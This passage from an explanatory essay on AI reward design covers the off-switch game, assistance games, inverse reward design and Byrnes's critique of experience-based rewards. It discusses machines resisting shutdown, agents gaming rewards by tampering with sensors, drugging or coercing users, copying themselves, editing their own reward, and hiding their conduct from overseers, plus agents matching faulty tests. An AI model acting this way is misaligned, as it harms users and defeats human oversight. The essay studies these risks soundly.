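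*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) supplies the usual terms. A human acts pedagogically by choosing actions partly for what they convey, and a machine is pragmatic if it interprets the actions as chosen that way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that, in a simulated cooking task, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic machine got more value than a pair using standard IRL.

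### The off-switch argument

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever the objective is. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine unsure of its objective can have a reason to let people switch it off.

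In their game, the machine is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U and the machine does not. The machine can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the machine waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Because a rational human's decision gives useful information about U, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

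The argument can fail when the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting in this example is worth 8 − 12e, and the machine does better to act without asking once e exceeds one third. If the machine is 98 per cent sure that the action is good, an error rate of 4 per cent is enough. If it is completely sure, any error rate above zero is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general condition for a machine whose estimate of U has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

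incentive to wait = σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess)

The slope is how fast the probability of permission rises as U rises. The machine waits if the result is positive, which requires enough uncertainty and a human whose decisions depend on what is good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary when the human is boundedly rational. Sometimes the machine should not wait. For example, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

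Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The best-known objection is that the machine will defer to people only while it is uncertain about the reward. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute between Russell's group at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The machine defers because people have information about the reward that it lacks. Once it has learned everything it can from them, an attempt to switch it off gives it no new information, so it has no reason to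 defer. Defenders reply that a machine which has learned the right reward no longer needs an off switch. That seems correct, but it doesn't cover a machine that has become certain of a wrong reward because its prior or its model of human behaviour ruled out the right one.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs such a case from a single programming error. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1 and shutdown is worth 0. In one machine out of ten, a sign error makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the alternatives, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, including shutdown. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and can never gain more than 2 in the others. With a switch that works regardless of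 the machine's calculations, the human can order the safe action, shut down any machine that disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average. The switch fails if the machine can reach its goal by a path on which the switch has no effect, but Carey would still rather depend on one small, verified piece of code than on an entire prior being free of errors.

A machine with the right objective may bypass a rational human too, if each knows something that the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that deletes files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. The payoffs are:

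| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. When one party knows everything the other knows, that party should decide. When each knows something the other doesn't, the results are less intuitive, and giving the user more information can make it optimal for the assistant to ask less often.

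In this example the user is better off when the assistant doesn't ask, so the assistant acts correctly by the game's standard. But a designer who wants the switch to work every time needs more than uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective that no amount of task reward can outweigh.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Pressing an off switch is a choice, and so is giving a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues therefore use the soft-optimal formula for both, and for most other things people do around robots:

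probability of choice c = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here β is the inverse of the temperature, so a high β means few mistakes. The new element is ψ, the grounding function, which translates each option into something the robot could do. It is needed because a reward function can score a robot's movements but not a sentence or the press of a button. To apply the formula, a designer has to say which options the person had and what each one stands for:

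| What the person does | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two runs | The two runs | The run itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Every possible run | The run itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The run so far followed by standing still, or the run as planned |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
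| Writes a reward function | Every reward they might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state it could be in | The histories that end in that state |

Once the options are on a common scale, Bayes' rule can combine all of this evidence into one estimate. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that nobody observes the options. If somebody switches a robot off to save its battery, but the only reason the designer has listed is to stop what the robot was about to do, the robot will learn something false.

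### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to the reward functions that designers write. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep to dirt paths where it can. Her reward achieves this on her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

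The paper assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them:

probability of writing w̃, given true weights w* ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ for the feature counts the robot produces on the training maps when it follows those weights. Changing the weight on grass would change the robot's path on those maps, so the weight Alice chose is evidence about how much she dislikes grass. But the path would stay the same whatever weight she gave lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. Similarly, the fitness app gives 10 points for every ride, but if its designers tested it only on bicycles that never wore out, those points are no evidence of what riding a worn one is worth.

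The exact calculation requires comparing w̃ with every other reward Alice could have written. An approximation that takes less computation treats φ̃ as the average of β expert demonstrations and runs maximum entropy IRL on it. A larger β means the robot treats Alice as a more reliable designer.

A robot that knows the lava weight is uncertain may still enter the lava, because an agent that maximises expected reward over many candidate rewards behaves exactly as if it had their average. In the off-switch game, uncertainty mattered because the human could still give the machine information. Here the robot gets no further information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it cautious. It samples plausible weights, scores each square of the map using the sampled weight that gives that square the lowest reward, and plans its route on those scores.

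On test maps with 5 per cent lava, this robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. This was still true when the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings whose pattern depended on the terrain. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for a target. The method also worked when two sensors that had agreed in training later disagreed, because the robot headed for a target that both recognised.

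The paper acknowledges that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold, and that it would be better for the robot to ask Alice. The model also treats her mistakes as random, although designers who forget to account for lava once will probably forget again. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. Each written reward is then evidence about the same true reward.

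### A tidy room as evidence

People who write reward functions usually remember what the robot should do and forget what it should leave alone. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer these omitted preferences from the state of the environment. In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never watched her do anything, but it can infer that she probably cares about the vase, because she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact.

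To turn this into a calculation, the method adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the room as the robot finds it, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

A past is a sequence of states and actions, and the maximum causal entropy model gives its probability under each θ. Suppose Alice has crossed a room containing a vase five times, and someone indifferent to vases would walk through it on half of their crossings. For that person, the five crossings have 32 equally likely combinations of routes, and only one leaves the vase intact. An intact vase therefore has a likelihood of 1/32 if Alice is indifferent and close to 1 if she cares, so an observer who began with even odds should now be 97 per cent sure that she cares. The carpet looks the same whether or not she walked on it, so its appearance is almost no evidence of whether she minds walking on it.

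The algorithm finds the best θ by gradient steps. For each possible past, it computes the gradient that IRL would use if that past were a demonstration. It then averages these gradients, weighting each by how probable its past is given the room and the current θ. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the written one.

Shah and colleagues compared the inferred reward with two simpler safeguards, a penalty for changing anything and a penalty for making states unreachable, in small grid worlds. All three protected the vase. When a toy train was running in the room, the penalty for changes led the robot to step on the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. With the inferred reward, the robot left the train intact. In another test, the basket held two apples that Alice had picked, and the robot continued picking apples even though the written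 reward was zero everywhere. Neither penalty could have produced this behavior, though people may not always want a robot to take on tasks it wasn't given.

The method did worse than both penalties when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. Oddly, the robot spared this vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider pasts in which she walked by. What the robot inferred also depended on how long it assumed she had been there. If it assumes she has had 100 time steps and she has picked only two apples, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples.

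These experiments gave the robot the transition dynamics and a hand-made list of features, neither of which it would be given in a real house. The method also misses things that people want but did nothing to bring about. For example, a robot using it would not infer that anyone wants oxygen in the air, because the oxygen is there in spite of human activity.

### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

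Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player and an assistant build a house together, but only the player can see the plan. They earn a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose a point for each mistake.

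PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Even after extra tuning, its assistant built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on it. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A tree search, adapted from the AlphaZero program for chess and Go, then uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

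Training takes far more games than people could play, so it needs a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and tried eight simulations. Players that simply maximised reward built faster than people do and predicted their moves badly. Players that only copied the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best simulation combined copying with planning, and the researchers used it to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models:

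| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the player's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times. After one practice build, they worked alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. If the walls were too high and the player broke a block or two, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks.

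The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give responses that people rate highly and which the researchers hope to replace. They left it out because they thought single moves, such as a step to the left, were too hard for people to rate. The assistant also faced an easier kind of uncertainty. It had to work out which house the player wanted, but it learned about houses from the same collection that supplied the test plans, and the researchers had written the scoring rule themselves. The study is good evidence that large assistance games are computationally feasible, but it does not test the situation that worried Carey, in which the true reward is missing from the machine's list of possible rewards.

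### What the newest results assume about people

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. In the long run, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks slowly. Leaving constants aside, it falls to a tenth after 10,000 rounds, or to a hundredth if the two sides agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e unless the complexity classes RP and NP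 are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

The assistant can use any of a wide range of standard learning methods. The human does most of the work. In every round, the human must compute a plan for both players from all the preferences so far, then play the human half of it. The plan changes rarely, which gives the assistant time to adjust. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to anything the assistant does. The assistant also sees the reward at the end of each round, which it never does in the original game. These are strong assumptions, so the theorem is more informative about what two cooperating programs can achieve than about people.

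Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, require less calculation from the human but expect deliberate teaching. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either an upright L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a shape only two blocks high, which needs a block at the side next. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that someone who wants the L is equally likely to place either block first. If it gives the low shape a starting probability b, a block at the side raises that only to 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 25 per cent rises to 40 per cent, so the robot still considers the L more likely and completes it. A person who wants the low shape can't prevent this, because a block on top would be even stronger evidence for the L.

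Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person anticipates how an ordinary IRL robot would react. If that person wanted the L, they would put the block on top, because that rules out the low shape. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape, whatever probabilities it started with. In games where every goal has an action that singles it out like this, one move reveals the goal and the pair can play optimally from then on. The paper argues that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, since it responds more strongly to what they do. But someone who wants the L and places the side block first will get the wrong shape.

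## The case for taking rewards from signals in the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games both get the reward from people's behaviour, their corrections or the state of their rooms. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that agents which depend on human judgement will stop improving too early. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose taking rewards from the measured results of an agent's actions.

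Silver and Sutton mainly criticize the way companies train chatbots. An expert rates an answer, or picks the best of several, before anyone has acted on it, which they call human prejudgement. Suppose a trainer compares two exercise plans on paper and always prefers the first, even though it would lower the client's resting heart rate by 4 beats a minute and the second would lower it by 6. An agent rewarded according to the trainer's ratings will learn to propose the first plan, and more of those ratings would only strengthen that preference. If the reward came from the client's heart rate instead, the agent could try both plans and learn that the second works better.

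The limit here is what the trainer can recognise, which may be well above what the trainer can do. Someone who can't write a funny joke can often tell which of two jokes is funnier, so an agent could learn from that person's choices and become funnier than them. Silver and Sutton therefore overstate the limit when they write that such agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Their argument is stronger where nobody can recognise the better option in advance. They suggest that an agent that learned from expert answers 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms. Experiments would have helped correct those explanations in a way that more answers from the same experts wouldn't.

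Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming and tensile strength for one designing materials. People can supply grounded rewards too, by reporting consequences. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it tasted good gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging the cake. A patient who rates medical advice on first reading it is also prejudging, but can give a grounded reward by reporting the next day whether the headache has gone.

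### Two levels of learning

Silver and Sutton cite an argument that a single grounded signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal takes many skills to achieve in a complicated world. But an agent that maximises one fixed signal is little use to someone who wants something else, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme.

At the lower level, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A neural network computes that reward from what happens in the environment and from the agent's exchanges with the user. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might return their exam results. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the network to make them more satisfied.

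Silver and Sutton give no equations, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

reward = thousands of steps + w × hours of sleep

Suppose the agent can recommend a plan with 14,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep a day, or one with 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep.

| w | Reward for the active plan | Reward for the restful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 26 | 25 |
| 3 | 32 | 33 |

With w at 1, the agent recommends the active plan, and the user complains of being tired. The system raises w to 2, but the recommendation stays the same and the user complains again. Once w passes 2.5, the agent switches to the restful plan. Two complaints are enough to redirect the agent, even though it may have learned each plan's effects on the user from thousands of tracker readings. The scheme's main attraction is that a small amount of human feedback can steer a large amount of learning that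 needs no human involvement.

The designer still has to make most of the choices by hand. In this example, the designer chose steps and sleep, the device that measures them, a weighted sum to combine them, and a rule for turning complaints into changes in w. The user's complaints change only w. If walking hurts the user's knee and nothing measures pain, no value of w can distinguish a painful walk from a pleasant one. A neural network can combine signals in more complicated ways, but it can use only the signals that somebody connects to it. Silver and Sutton's list of signals available in the world includes profit, likes and power as well as health metrics. They don't explain how the network would select the signals that matter for fitness before it had any feedback.

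Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed objects to training on synthetic data because human experts have to decide which data are good, which makes the experts the bottleneck. The same objection applies to grounded rewards as long as experts have to decide which signals are good.

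### Proofs and programs

Grounded rewards work best where a program can check the result. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies every step. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with the checker. According to Silver and Sutton, it was the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

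Mathematics is a much easier case than fitness. The checker runs quickly and with little computation, so the agent can make millions of attempts. The signal also matches the goal, because a sound checker accepts only valid proofs, whereas a high step count may not mean that someone is healthier. Sutton adds in the podcast that programs can plan well in games and mathematics because the effect of each move is known in advance. In most other settings, an agent must first learn a model of what its actions do, and he thinks the field has not yet shown that agents can learn such a model and then plan with it. Even in mathematics, people usually choose which theorem to prove and how to state it formally, and if they state it wrongly, the agent earns the full reward for proving the wrong theorem.

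Computer code is nearly as good a case, since an agent can run its program and see whether it passes the tests. But tests check only some of what a program should do, and they can contain mistakes. Some of Vaid's agents returned the wrong answer that a faulty test expected. They weren't learning from the tests, but if they had been, a reward for passing would have reinforced the cheating and discouraged correct programs.

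### What a capable agent could do with the signals

Steven Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents goals that are safe for people. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their scheme would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

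One reason is that a sufficiently capable agent could raise any of these signals in ways nobody wants. It could take the step tracker off the user and attach it to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase their sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. If the reward were the user's Spanish exam result in five years, the agent could gain by acquiring money and making copies of itself in case these proved useful, or by bribing the examiner.

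Silver and Sutton intend the upper level to catch such cases, since users would presumably complain if the agent forced them to exercise. Byrnes imagines this level as two buttons, marked good and bad, and a small learning system that uses the button presses to weight perhaps 100 measurements. He argues that a clever way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every setting gives a capable agent a reason to do something terrible, and calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The small example above already has this problem. Any positive w rewards drugging the user, any negative w rewards keeping them awake, and when w is zero the agent can still earn points with the paint shaker.

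In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another view of the scheme, in which the user's feedback is the agent's overall objective and the other signals are a means of increasing it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then gain by forcing the user to give good feedback, or by changing the user so that they want to give it. An assistance game is better designed on this point, at least in theory, because it treats the user's feedback as evidence about a reward that the agent can't alter. Praise the agent obtains by force gives it no information about that reward.

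Byrnes also argues that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if the reward function were right. He considers agents that judge plans with a critic, a learned value function that predicts how much reward will follow. Training makes the critic accurate in familiar situations, but it may be wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Normally the reward corrects the critic after the agent acts, but this comes too late for some plans, such as those in which the agent copies itself to another computer or rewrites its own reward function.

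His clearest example is people who refuse to try an addictive drug. In his account, the brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but their learned values lead them to reject it before they try it. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, in effect editing their own reward function to agree with their values. Most of us approve of this, but we are judging it from the agent's side. A designer who relied on the reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to edit it.

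Today, designers handle such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money. It fails once an agent plans well enough to treat intervention as an obstacle, because the agent can then hide what it is doing until the designers can no longer stop it.

He thinks people underestimate this danger because they are used to dealing with other people. Most people have innate drives that make kindness and fitting in intrinsically rewarding, and language models acquire similar habits by imitating human text. An agent that learned mainly from heart rates and exam results would have neither those drives nor the habits learned from human text.

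Byrnes claims that every combination of signals is dangerous, but he supports this with examples rather than a proof. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues partly supports him, because it implies that an agent can usually raise an imperfect reward while lowering the true one, though perhaps not by much. Still, Byrnes is asking for a reason to expect a very capable agent to behave well, and the fact that weaker agents haven't found the worst policies gives little reason to expect that.

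### Replies from Silver, Sutton and others

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this criticism. They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their scheme offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". But they argue that people could correct a bad reward before it did too much harm. If an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. People similarly revise the goals they set for each other after somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton also expect the slowness of real experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI could improve itself.

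Silver made the same argument about paperclips on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes, though he added that he didn't "want to claim that we have the answers". The argument works for an agent that does harm openly while people can still correct it. It doesn't explain why an agent whose reward depends on signs of distress would leave those signs alone, or why an agent maximising paperclips would let anyone change its reward, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

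Kahn reported in January 2026 that David Silver had left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). Silver says in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026) that developing agents inside simulations will help with safety, because researchers can see how the agents treat others, including less intelligent ones. That should expose an openly callous agent, but not the kind Byrnes worries about, which behaves well for as long as it expects a correction. The forecasting company FutureSearch found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from Ineffable after Ineffable's training cluster came online in June 2026, so there is little evidence to test either view.

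One way to reduce the danger is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent then gains little from a five-year plan to acquire power, but it also loses the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers, working on a technique called MONA, try to avoid effective strategies that people don't understand, whereas Silver and Sutton seek them. A rater who has to approve plans beforehand will block some brilliant ones, but may also block some disastrous ones for the same reason. Replacing the rater's judgment with signals from the environment removes this check.

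In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader argued that companies would have to solve much of the problem for their own sake. AlphaZero became superhuman at games in which cheating was hardly possible. An AI researcher that learned to write impressive papers with worthless results would be useless, so progress would stall until somebody found a fix. Byrnes replied that companies could get by with a reward button. The owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, checks how it got there, and then presses the button. Rewards would be very infrequent, but Byrnes expects any highly capable agent to be able to learn from them. The arrangement would be profitable until the agent became able to seize the button. The reader conceded that this could become dangerous if the button's security failed.

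The button helps only when people can eventually tell success from failure. Byrnes thinks it would be inadequate for alignment research, which studies how to make AI pursue what people intend. The agent would earn its reward by convincing people, and alignment researchers have disagreed for so long that some of them must have found wrong arguments convincing. If he is right, Silver and Sutton's ceiling would apply again to alignment, the problem their scheme leaves unsolved. The reader wasn't persuaded, because in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

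Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists. In December 2025 he called for more work on finding one in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function doesn't have to produce a ruthless agent. He suspects these instincts reward people partly for what they are thinking, not only for what happens to them. For example, many people wouldn't enjoy being admired for a proof they had stolen, even if nobody ever found out. A reward based on heart rate or exam results can't make that distinction, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the brain makes it.

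Another reader doubted that an agent could learn to care about real outcomes from its own rewards. The reader argued that a slightly cleverer agent would stop caring about the button and care about the wire behind it instead. Byrnes answered that an agent comes to want whatever has preceded its rewards, so it might well value the button and never touch the wire. The reader still thought this was too fragile to rely on. The reader believed that people care about more than their own feelings because of evolution, not anything they learn in their lifetimes, so designers should also do some of the learning outside the agent.

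## The case for letting evolution or search find the reward

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, infers that animals' preferences must have evolved, since nature supplies no reward function. A designer could imitate evolution by specifying only what counts as success and having a program search for a reward function that leads to it.

Bodily needs are the obvious source of animal rewards. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from needs such as hunger and thirst, or from things an animal has learned to associate with them. In the modern version that *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews, a drive measures how far the body is from a set point, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls. If the drive is the squared distance from a body temperature of 37°C, it is 4 at 35°C and 1 at 36°C, so warming from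 35°C to 36°C gives a reward of 3. Hamidi and Deacon point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2026) that such theories don't explain where the set points and drives come from, and rely on evolution to supply both.

Bodily needs also fail to explain a lot of behaviour. In 1950 Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles for no external reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude from such evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself. Children start exploring too soon after birth to have learned that it leads to food. Exploration also stays rewarding even if food never follows, whereas a reward learned through association with food fades unless the two keep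 occurring together.

### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already turned this idea into a search problem. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole lifetime, for example by counting the meals it ate. The agent doesn't learn from that score. It learns from an inner reward function r, and the best r is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

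r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], with h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩ and M ∼ P

Here M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and h is the history of agent A learning from r in that environment over its lifetime.

This nests one search inside another. In the inner search, the agent learns a policy for its own environment within its lifetime. The outer search compares reward functions across many environments, so it can exploit only what those environments have in common. If food is always in boxes but the boxes are in different places in each environment, the reward function can reward opening boxes, and each agent has to learn where its own boxes are.

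The candidates include a reward that gives the agent points for fitness as it gains it, such as one point per meal. The best reward therefore can't, by definition, do worse than this one. Singh and colleagues ran experiments to see whether it does better.

### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, a Q-learning agent ran for 75,000 steps in a small grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added one point of fitness and water added none, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, which amounts to a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. If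 the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

The second experiment put the food in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives playing with the boxes, and could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared. They also ran back and forth between the two boxes, which usually yielded more food than waiting at one. Agents that learned from fitness alone mostly stayed near a single box until it closed.

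The largest difference came in the third experiment, which Singh and colleagues added in 2010. A bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned using a model of the world learned from experience, but the model did not record which corridors the bird had just checked. The researchers searched over weighted sums of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in its current location.

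| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded for fitness did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food where the bird had found food before, so it got stuck. The novelty reward led the bird to check the corridors one after another.

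### Why fitness can be a poor reward

The cyclist from the first section is a small example of this effect. Suppose the fitness function is the rider's original rewards, and the rider can think only about today. Riding the worn bicycle earns 3 and repairing it earns 0, so this rider never repairs it, and a worn bicycle is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6. If we add an inner reward of 4 for taking a worn bicycle to the shop, the rider repairs it, and the worn bicycle is worth 8 by the original rewards. A rider who could plan ahead would repair it anyway and gain nothing from the inner reward.

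Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured this in a version of the worm world where the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. At zero steps, it moved at random whatever its reward. At eight or more, it could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, and no inner reward did better than fitness itself. Between those depths, a well-chosen inner reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. They conjecture that this holds generally, so an agent without limits would gain nothing from an inner reward that differs from fitness.

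Short lives have a similar effect. Q-learning would eventually find the fitness-maximising policy in the first two worlds if the world stayed the same and the agent lived long enough, but fitness depends on the food eaten along the way. Potential shaping, which changes the reward in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, can speed up learning. But it can't help a bird whose best policy under the fitness reward, given its faulty model, is to stay stuck. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a related conclusion about people. If people fully understood cause and effect, wanting as many descendants as possible would be best for their fitness, but since they don't, wanting food and sex works better.

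The argument is therefore strongest for weak learners, and a reward that suits a weak learner may not suit a better one. If the bird could see every worm and plan perfectly, a reward weighted mostly toward novelty would probably make it take needless detours.

### Searching faster

Singh and colleagues tried tens of thousands of rewards to set a handful of numbers, which would be impractical for a reward with many more. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which breeds small programs by recombining and altering the best ones. In the hungry-thirsty world, it found better rewards than the exhaustive search had, and irrelevant random inputs slowed it only a little. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward within a single agent lifetime. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards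 Capture?* (2019) extended the gradient approach to many lifetimes. An agent updates its policy several times using the learned reward. The method then calculates how a small change to the reward would have affected those updates and the resulting outcome, and changes the reward in the direction that would have improved it.

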